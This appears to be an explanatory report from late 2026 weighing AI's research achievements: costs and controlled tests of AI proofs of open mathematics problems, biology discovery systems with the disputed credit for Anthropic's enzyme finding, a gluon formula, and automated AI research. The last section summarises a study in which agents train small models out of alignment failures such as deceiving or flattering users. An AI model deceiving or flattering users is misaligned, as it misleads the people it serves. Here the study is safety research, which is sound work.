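OpenAI's results reportedly cost from about $200 per problem to several million dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes result in the "millions of dollars". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated it at several million in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

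OpenAI says that Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost about $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rate. Some news reports, including one by Enter.co, give a figure of $15 million. That matches Willison's calculation, at the same rate, for the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried in that effort. Both sums are rough, because OpenAI used an unreleased model with no public price.

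| Result (2026) | Size of the effort | Cost | Who gives the cost | Does it include failed problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's ten results, August | Not disclosed | About $2,000 in tokens for all ten | OpenAI | No |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | "Millions of dollars" | OpenAI, in Axios | Not stated |
| All the problems in OpenAI's September effort | 300 billion output tokens | $15 million | Willison's calculation | Yes |
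| October release | Mostly one agent and one prompt per paper | Computing equal to three hours of ChatGPT Pro per average result | OpenAI, in Business Standard | Apparently not |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | One mathematician and Claude, about six weeks | Not disclosed | – | – |

OpenAI gives the $2,000 figure as the total for all ten problems, at the prices of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, though Willison took it as the cost of each one. The average is about $200 per problem, or perhaps $400 at Astra's later prices, which were about twice as high. The total leaves out what OpenAI spent on problems that Astra could not solve.

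The October average also leaves out time spent on unsolved problems, since thezvi describes it as the computing used per solution found. If the model spent three hours on each of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, solved or not, the total was about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families of results. That is still very little for problems of this kind, so repeated attempts explain much less of the October release than of Navier–Stokes.

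Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) allows a model four attempts at an unsolved problem, with a million output tokens for each. In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI's agents used 130,000 times as many tokens as one of those attempts allows. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and built on each other's partial results, much as AlphaEvolve builds on its earlier programs. The formula for independent attempts therefore doesn't apply, because the agents did not make 10,000 separate tries. In Bostrom's terms, this is closest to a collective superintelligence, though a narrow one.

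### The same problems and the same money

OpenAI's own figures cannot show whether the advantage came from a better model or a bigger budget, because the problems, the models and the spending all changed together. Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to hold the problems and the spending fixed. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from those still open on his website in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution, if a person found it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

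Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours. It had no human help or internet access, but it could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and the Comparator program checked the proof.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so $300 bought about half as many. Astra therefore did not do better by writing more. Its price was not yet public during the test, so the software allowed it up to about $570 per problem, but Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost $300 or less.

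The repeat runs make it much less likely that luck explains Astra's two successes against the other models' none, a difference that would normally be too small to trust. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra disproved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and proved the other in all four. The other four models had one attempt each at both conjectures. If each of those eight attempts had an even chance of success, the probability that all would fail was 1 in 256. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs and another three among its four proofs.

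This is the best evidence so far that a newer model is better at the same cost, but it has an important weakness because it tests skill in Lean as well as in mathematics. The unit distance proof was 18 pages in ordinary language, but a Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib did not contain. An older model might have found a correct argument and then run out of money while formalising it, so part of Astra's lead could come from being better at formalisation.

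### What more attempts bought

Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts at most of the problems, often with more money. It solved three further conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
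| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's problems still open. It asks for n whole numbers such that every selection from them has a different total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) work, and the largest of n such numbers is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős thought the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough. Astra would have missed this result with a budget of $300, and could easily have missed it in a single attempt.

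The extra attempts didn't help on the other problems. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of them and solved none. If its average chance per attempt had been 5%, the probability of 172 failures would have been less than one in 6,000. Its average chance on those problems was probably below 2%.

That doesn't prove the problems were beyond Astra. Each got only about three attempts, and a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all three 97% of the time. At that rate, 300 attempts would probably be enough to solve it, which would cost about $90,000 per problem at $300 per attempt. If the chance is one in a million, no realistic budget would be enough. Three attempts are too few to distinguish these two cases.

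The test also shows that the price of a successful attempt can be misleading. Astra's two solutions in the main test cost $218 and $247, close to the cost of each of OpenAI's ten results in August. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000 once failures are included. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. OpenAI's problems in August were different, so its failure rate may have been higher or lower.

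Epoch AI reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. Astra had failed to solve 12 of the 17. OpenAI's newer model seems to have solved many of those 12 with one prompt each, after Astra's repeated attempts had failed. OpenAI ran the newer model itself, so this comparison is less fair than Epoch AI's own test, but the result is hard to explain unless the newer model was better at finding proofs.

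### Could older models have done it?

Some people think older models could have found many of these proofs if anyone had asked. Soon after OpenAI announced Astra's ten results, thezvi wrote that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had proved in ordinary chats that non-sofic groups exist. A user called Sauers said after the October release that agents running on Sol, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had already solved some of those problems. thezvi called this a "mathematical proofs overhang", meaning models could prove more than people had thought to ask for.

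The reports are plausible, and they are consistent with amateurs having solved Erdős problems with public models early in the year. But none of them came from a controlled test. OpenAI's proof about non-sofic groups was already public when the other models tried, so any model with web access could have read it. Even if a model had no web access, the person prompting it knew that such groups exist and that an AI could find the proof. Both facts are useful when looking for a proof, and the experts on the unit distance conjecture had no comparable information.

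The rumour that prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort was a hint of the same kind. Willison compares it to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. A hint that a problem can be solved helps people decide where to spend millions of dollars on attempts, but it doesn't make any single attempt better.

If the overhang is large, some of Astra's fame in August came from choosing the right questions and asking them all at once. But that cannot explain all of it, because Epoch AI tested Sol and Fable on the same 68 questions as Astra and they solved none.

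### Does training add ability or reliability?

Researchers argued over a similar question in 2025. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training by counting how many problems each could solve at least once in k attempts.

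The trained models did better on one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. In terms of the formula, the training had raised p where it was already above zero and lowered it on a few problems.

Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that many of the original models' successes were lucky guesses that reached the right final number through bad reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead even after many attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It then solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt.

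The dispute depends partly on what counts as an ability. A model that typed at random would have some tiny chance of writing any proof, but nobody would say it could prove theorems. Training that raised the chance of success per attempt from one in a million to 1% might count as only a gain in reliability, but it would raise the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts from 0.03% to 95%. With that many attempts at an open problem, the model would go from almost certainly failing to probably finding a proof. These experiments also used small models and problems with known answers, so they provide little direct evidence about Astra.

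### What would be a fair budget for people?

thezvi quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who asked what mathematicians would have achieved with the same resources and strong incentives to finish proofs. If a mathematician costs $200,000 a year, the $6.5 million estimate for Navier–Stokes would pay for about 32 years of work. The $2,000 for Astra's ten results would pay for about two and a half working days, which is plainly not enough for ten major problems.

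thezvi doubts that more money would help people much in the short term. Good mathematicians are few, they already work hard, and new ones take years to train. A company can start 10,000 agents in an afternoon. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, equal to about 440 working years or 11 full careers. An hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of an expert's, but on this measure the AI's budget was not small.

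Human experts had spent more time than the AI on some of the same problems and still did worse. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* reports that Jake Boggan had worked for 24 years on one of the conjectures in the October release. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that the Fields Medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 problems in the release that he had worked on for years.

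But some of the experts' time went into methods that the AI then used. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent years on a technique that builds a singularity in a fluid from an infinite series of layers. By 2023 they had used it to make a version of the Euler equations break down, though with an outside force that was not smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on their work, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called them the heroes of the story. A fair account would therefore include their years in the work behind OpenAI's proof.

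An article from June, reposted by SoylentNews (2026), proposed that AI has breadth and persistence, while people can think more deeply about one problem. The October results have weakened the claim about people, because one agent often needed only a few hours to solve problems that specialists had studied for years.

Comparisons are fairest when a person and a model start from the same place. Ernest Ryu, a former UCLA mathematics professor who now works at OpenAI, said on the company's podcast that he spent more than 40 hours on a 42-year-old optimisation problem without success, then solved it in 12 hours with ChatGPT (reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*). Ryu steered the model and caught its errors, and his first 40 hours probably helped, so the case doesn't show what either could have done alone.

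A cleaner example involves a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT. In May, Timothy Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro the paper and asked it to improve the main bound. It did so in less than an hour, with an idea that Rajagopal thought was original. He said he would have been "very proud to come up with" the idea "after a week or two of pondering", according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*. By his estimate, and assuming a 40-hour week, the model was at least forty times faster than a talented student at producing an idea that the student could have had himself.

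## Has AI made scientific discoveries that leading scientists could not?

In mathematics, AI has settled questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. As of early December 2026, none of the best-known cases in biology or physics came close. AI systems had made discoveries in both fields, sometimes very quickly, but people had usually already found the same thing or had never looked hard for it.

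### Genes that borrow a virus's tail

Google's Co-Scientist is best known for a hypothesis about bacteria that a team at Imperial College London had already reached but not yet published. The hypothesis concerns capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect them. A phage has a shell (capsid) that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. A cf-PICI has the genes for a shell but needs a phage's tail.

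A phage's tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, yet the Imperial team, led by the microbiologist José Penadés, had found the same cf-PICIs in different species. The team's experiments showed that this happens because a cf-PICI's shell can join to tails from different phages, and each kind of tail lets the DNA into different bacteria.

The team then put the question to Co-Scientist, which runs on Google's Gemini models. A scientist types in a research goal, and several AI agents work on it:

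1. A Generation agent proposes hypotheses, drawing on published papers and simulated debates.
2. A Reflection agent criticises them and searches the web to catch implausible ones.
3. A Ranking agent compares them in pairs, like players in a tournament, and gives each an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have.
4. An Evolution agent improves the hypotheses, which then compete again.

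Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that the system proposed the same explanation as the Imperial team's unpublished work. According to the Imperial account cited in *Scientific slop*, a review of AI in genomics, Co-Scientist took days to reproduce a hypothesis that had taken years by conventional means.

That comparison unfairly favors the AI, because the team's years included laboratory work and Co-Scientist did none. Earlier papers also contained much of the answer. In 2023 Penadés's team had published evidence that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages, and Co-Scientist had that paper. Penadés told New Scientist in 2025 that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. His team had at first assumed that a cf-PICI could only use tails from a phage infecting the same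 cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded partly because it did not rely on that assumption. That would be useful in research, but people had already found the answer, and they chose the question knowing that it had one.

Gottweis and colleagues also compared Co-Scientist with experts on 15 difficult biomedical problems. Seven researchers with doctorates wrote down their best guesses, and Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher Elo ratings. But Co-Scientist's own system produced those ratings, and an expert with months to think could produce much more than a best guess.

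The experts then judged the output of four AI systems on 11 of the problems. They ranked Co-Scientist first overall, with an average rank of 2.36. The preference was slight, since random ranking would give an average of 2.5. They rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

Laboratory tests supported some of Co-Scientist's other proposals. Several existing drugs it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells in a dish, at concentrations patients could receive. Tests in miniature livers grown from human cells also supported the targets it proposed for treating liver fibrosis, or scarring. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that researchers already knew the liver drugs Co-Scientist had identified could reduce scarring. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026)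 calls the hypotheses largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that".

### Robin and a common cause of blindness

Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, went further than Co-Scientist by analysing experimental results and using them to choose the next experiments. It used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia (2026), so its results are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

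FutureHouse asked the AI system Robin for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in rich countries. Robin has three specialised agents: Crow finds papers, Falcon reviews them in depth and Finch analyses data. BestHub's *AI Scientific Assistants Rise* reports that Robin went through 551 papers in about half an hour, picked out ten possible mechanisms of the disease and proposed thirty drug candidates.

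Robin chose to focus on cells at the back of the eye that clear away debris from the light-sensitive cells, which they do less well in this disease. People tested the drugs it suggested on these cells in the laboratory, and Finch analysed the measurements. One drug that increased the clearing was a ROCK inhibitor. Robin suggested an experiment to find out how it worked, and the results pointed to a gene that helps cells get rid of fat. Robin then proposed ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma.

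According to Nature Asia, nobody had previously proposed the drug for this condition. The idea was new only in a narrow sense, because it connected a known drug with a known disease, and other laboratories had already studied ROCK inhibitors in this type of eye cell. Specialists have long wanted a good treatment for dry macular degeneration, so a cure would be a strong case of AI succeeding where they had failed. But Robin's evidence comes from cells in a dish, and the researchers say the treatment still needs preclinical tests and clinical trials.

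### How often is Kosmos right?

Kosmos, FutureHouse's successor to Robin, is unusual because its makers measured how often its statements were accurate. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released it in November 2025. A user supplies a dataset and a goal, and Kosmos works for up to 12 hours. In a typical run, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code.

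Edison had outside scientists check 102 statements from Kosmos's reports, and they judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate varied greatly with the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about published papers | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine evidence | 57.9% |

Discoveries usually come from interpretation, and Kosmos's interpretations were right not much more than half the time. Its overall accuracy of 79.4% is also low for a long argument. If a conclusion depends on five statements and each has an independent 79.4% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 32% of the time.

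Edison described seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three reproduced existing findings that, according to Edison, Kosmos had not seen. The other four were new. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one long run did as much work as they would have done in six months, but nobody gave an expert team the same data for six months to compare the results.

### A formula for gluons

A result in theoretical physics comes closer to the achievements in mathematics. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict what happens when gluons interact, physicists calculate a quantity called a scattering amplitude for each possible outcome, and its size determines how likely that outcome is. Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on whether its spin points along or against its direction of motion.

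If one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity, the standard argument gives an amplitude of zero at the simplest level of calculation. In February 2026 Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca, David Skinner, Andrew Strominger and Kevin Weil published a preprint showing that the amplitude need not be zero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. Real collisions can't produce this arrangement, but it is possible in a mathematical version of spacetime with two dimensions of time, which theorists use to study the structure of the equations.

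The physicists wanted a formula for any number of gluons, n. OpenAI describes how they got it:

1. The physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for n up to 6. The expressions were long, and their length grew extremely fast with n.
2. GPT-5.2 Pro rewrote these expressions in a much simpler form, noticed a pattern and guessed a formula for every n.
3. A version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI ran internally reasoned for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it.
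4. The physicists checked that the formula obeyed a known rule for building large amplitudes from smaller ones, and that it behaved correctly when the energy of one gluon approached zero.

The model therefore supplied the central formula, which leading theorists had not found. But they had discovered that there was something to look for and had done the calculations that revealed the pattern. The preprint doesn't show how long they had searched for the general formula before asking the model. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading theorist in this area, said in OpenAI's announcement that he had long felt computers might be able to automate the search for simple formulas. Lupsasca and Weil also worked for OpenAI, so the company was reporting on its own product.

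The question was about what follows from a theory, so answering it required no experiment. The answer was about as easy to check as a piece of mathematics, which helps explain why a language model did so well on this question in early 2026.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first finding from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, a researcher in Copenhagen said his group had already found the same thing.

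The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Biologists use such enzymes in many laboratory methods, and unusual ones can become new tools. Scientists similarly developed a valuable gene-editing method from CRISPR, a once-obscure system that bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses. CRISPR stores fragments of viral DNA between repeated sequences and uses them to recognise the same virus later.

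Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the search covered 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme. They selected 3,500 enzymes and then the 20 most promising. Anthropic estimates that the work would take an expert weeks or months. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that the work used about 210 million tokens. OpenAI's agents wrote about 600 times as many for the Navier–Stokes proof.

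One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in jumbo phages, which are phages with unusually large genomes. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It has three parts:

- a gene for the reverse transcriptase
- a neighbouring gene for a protein whose function nobody knows
- an array of repeated units, each about 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA) long

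An ordinary search program sorts genes by features chosen in advance, so it can miss oddities that nobody expected. Yoon and colleagues say that Claude found the pattern by reading the DNA directly, as an experienced biologist might. The agents had to decide for themselves what was interesting, which Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called "a real shift" from asking an AI to analyse a particular dataset.

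### What did the laboratory tests show?

Human scientists at Anthropic did all the laboratory work. They found that when a phage carrying the system infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the cell makes plenty of RNA from the array, in separate short pieces. This suggests that the repeats have a function, but it does not show whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses those pieces of RNA, or what the phage gains from them.

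Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote on X that the company suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", and shares in gene-editing companies fell. At the UN Security Council the same day, he more cautiously called the finding "preliminary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said the results did not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called them "genuinely intriguing" in a comment Anthropic published.

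A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described part of the system: the reverse transcriptase in a phage called MarsHill and the stretch of non-coding DNA beside it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports Anthropic's narrower claim that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the extra protein as parts of a larger system. Amodei also said a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system.

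### The Copenhagen group's claim

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even the narrower claim. His group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN the two results were "essentially the same finding". In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says his private Claude account contained drafts of his dissertation, analyses and descriptions of these systems.

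Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He says information about his group's work might have become part of the model's training, but he thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists used more prior knowledge and gave the model more direction than the company's description suggests.

Anthropic's preprint contains some evidence against the first explanation. The records of Claude's sessions show it examining the sequences and noticing the unusual repeats. Yoon and colleagues also found signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA in general. So Claude could have spotted the pattern without having seen it before. But earlier exposure may still have made the model more likely to treat this pattern as important. A better test would be to repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded anything.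 Both groups would still have to publish dated records to settle who knew what first.

The second explanation is that much of the credit may belong to people. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Peter Yoon, the lead author, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Choosing to look at reverse transcriptases was an expert decision, because biologists already knew that this family contained unusual systems. The agents did the long search that followed. Finkelstein says AI is better at finding a needle in a haystack than at an "imaginative breakthrough".

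The dispute matters a lot for credit and for scientists' trust in AI companies, but less for whether Claude did something that leading scientists could not. If Mestre is right, a small university group had already found the system. If he is wrong about how similar the findings are, Claude found something in a database where few people had looked for it. In neither case had experts tried and failed to find it. Mestre also used Claude extensively in his doctoral research, so his group's work does not clearly show what people can do without AI.

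If the findings match, Mestre's work would support the claim that the system is real, but it would not independently replicate Claude's search. That would require another group to give a model the same task without the same history, and nobody had reported doing this by early December.

### AlphaFold and other specialists

AlphaFold is the obvious example of AI doing something in science that experts could not. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids. Biologists had worked on the problem for about fifty years, and in 2020 AlphaFold was far more accurate than any rival in a contest whose organisers kept the true shapes secret. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

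AlphaFold succeeded at one narrow task, predicting protein shapes, for which the data were exceptionally good. It learned from a public database of about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. It cannot read a paper, choose a question or explain why a protein matters to a disease. Its success shows that AI can surpass all human experts at a scientific prediction, but it is weak evidence about whether a general model can think better than a scientist.

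General models can use such specialised models. Co-Scientist, for example, can use them to check its hypotheses. In February 2026 Anthropic's Jonah Cool told *Fortune* (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible" but that his company was instead working to embed AI in scientists' daily work. *Fortune* described his vision as agents that take over slow tasks so that people can make the discoveries. Seven months later, Amodei announced a "Claude-led discovery".

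Claude may already match the best specialists in protein design. A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target and can be useful as a drug or a laboratory test. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed binders for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of their designs bound, compared with a typical 10–15%, so a laboratory would need to make roughly half as many proteins to get the same number of binders. Some of the strongest designs bound several times more tightly than the best published result.

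Adaptyv, the company that tested the proteins in its automated laboratory, says that Claude matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. It also released the sequences and measurements, so other laboratories can repeat the tests. The typical success rate is a low standard for judging whether AI surpasses the best experts. The best published binder is a much better standard, but Anthropic chose its strongest designs for that comparison. A protein that binds tightly would also need much more work to become a medicine.

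A specialised genome model, trained on DNA sequences instead of text, also attracted attention in 2026. Samuel King and colleagues used it to design variants of ΦX174, a phage with only 5,386 nucleotides. According to the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, 16 of the nearly 300 designs tested in the laboratory (about 5%) produced working viruses. Each working design had to keep many interacting genes functional at once.

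The blogger eukaryote, who has some academic background in phages, questions how new the viruses were. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) compares the work to training a model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then giving it that poem's first line. The model would produce a variation on the same poem. On this view, the virus model had learned what one family of viruses looks like and could produce working variants, which is impressive but not the same as inventing a new kind of virus.

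### Why experiments slow AI down

The proof-checking program Lean can check a model's proof within minutes or hours. But in biology, cells take days or weeks to grow, and a clinical trial can take years. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that "biology is not maths", because at some point the intelligence has to work in the physical world. He thinks robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively.

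Experimental data are also noisy, so a laboratory test can pass drugs that don't work. As with an unreliable proof checker, the false successes can outnumber the real ones when few candidates work. Repeating the test helps, but each repetition takes more time and material. An AI that proposes ten times as many candidates makes this problem worse unless its candidates are also better.

No program can certify the final result either. A drug may affect cells in a dish for a reason that does not apply in the human body. Two laboratories may get different results because of a detail that neither wrote down. Sudre told CNN that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge". ART is now at that stage, and the 950 agents that found it in 21 hours can do little to speed up the experiments that would explain it.

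Robotic laboratories can remove part of the delay in testing ideas when the results can be scored. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how OpenAI connected a GPT model to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures, robots tested them, and the model used the measurements to choose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the companies reported a cost 40% below the previous best.

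This is the same propose-and-score method that AlphaEvolve uses for algorithms, with robots doing the scoring. It beat a record that human experts had set, but it used a number of experiments that few human teams could run. The advantage could come from the robots as much as from the model's ideas. The method also needs a quick, reliable measurement of progress, and nobody has one for questions such as what causes Alzheimer's disease.

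### Had leading scientists tried and missed?

The gluon formula comes closest to a finding that leading scientists had looked for and missed. The physicists had the first few cases and a clear reason to want the general formula, and the model found it before they did. But they had worked on it for far less time than mathematicians had spent on the unit distance conjecture, and they had discovered the exception themselves. The tightest protein binders and the cheaper protein recipe also beat the best published human results, but they improved a known quantity rather than revealing something that had puzzled a field.

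The contrast with mathematics is partly due to how scientists state their questions. Mathematicians keep lists of precise open problems, so anyone can see when a machine has solved one and how long people had tried. Few questions in biology are as precise. Researchers who fail to find a mechanism often change the question or wait for a better instrument, and leave no clear record that they tried. If AI made a discovery that had eluded experts, this would therefore be harder to show than in mathematics.

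The published evidence also predates the strongest models. *Nature* published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers in May 2026, but the research goals in Co-Scientist's main evaluation date from before 4 February 2025, and Robin's models came out in the first half of that year. The models that solved famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026 are far stronger, but any drug or mechanism they proposed would still be in its first laboratory tests. As of December 2026, it was too early to know whether AI had achieved less in the experimental sciences than in mathematics because its ideas there were weaker or because they took longer to test.

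## Can AI do original research on AI?

AI agents can beat skilled researchers at AI research tasks that have a fixed score, but in 2026 they did badly when they had to decide what would count as a good answer. Two studies from August show this difference in the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In one, Opus 4.8's methods for making AI models behave better scored higher than the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. In the other, it wrote papers on two open questions in machine learning, and experts on those questions rejected both papers.

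An AI that was better than people at AI research could help build an even better AI. Bostrom thought one form of superintelligence might lead to the others in this way.

### Fifty-two times as fast

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

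Claude's speedup is 13 times as large as the researcher's, but speed gains multiply, so the difference in the number of improvements is smaller. If each improvement makes the code 1.5 times as fast, it takes three to four to reach 4 times the original speed and about ten to reach 52 times. On that assumption, Claude found about three times as many improvements as the researcher would. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training runs would not speed up by the same amount. The human figure is for one working day, and a leading specialist with a month might get much further.

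Even a huge lead on this task may not mean better research judgement. Anthropic had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. Claude could make a change, time the code and try again, and AlphaEvolve depends on the same kind of feedback. Researchers often have to work out what to measure, and when an experiment takes a week, they have few chances to correct a bad guess.

In a test that Anthropic published in April, the agents did more of the research themselves. They had to find out how well a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97%.

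The agents designed every experiment themselves, but they worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times as much as two people work in a normal week. People chose the problem and the scoring. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### Agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used a larger group of people. It covered ten alignment failures (behaviours that developers don't want, such as deceiving or flattering users) in small models that anyone can download.

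For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each test trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor. The agents could see one another's results but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions for training.

Three to five safety tests measured each failure. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

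share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that achieved 90% on two tests and nothing on the third would score zero. Any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero.

The 28 people had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

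The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, do not call this a direct comparison, because the people could not test their ideas and improve them. The agents also tried about 150 methods per failure, compared with about four human ideas. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Later tests on questions the agents had never seen confirmed that their methods worked, but those tests compared the trained models with untrained ones and did not include the human ideas. Researchers at leading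 AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than these 28.

So the result is weak evidence of what the same people could have done with a computer and two days. But it shows that these people had no special insight the agents needed. When Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, the agents did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

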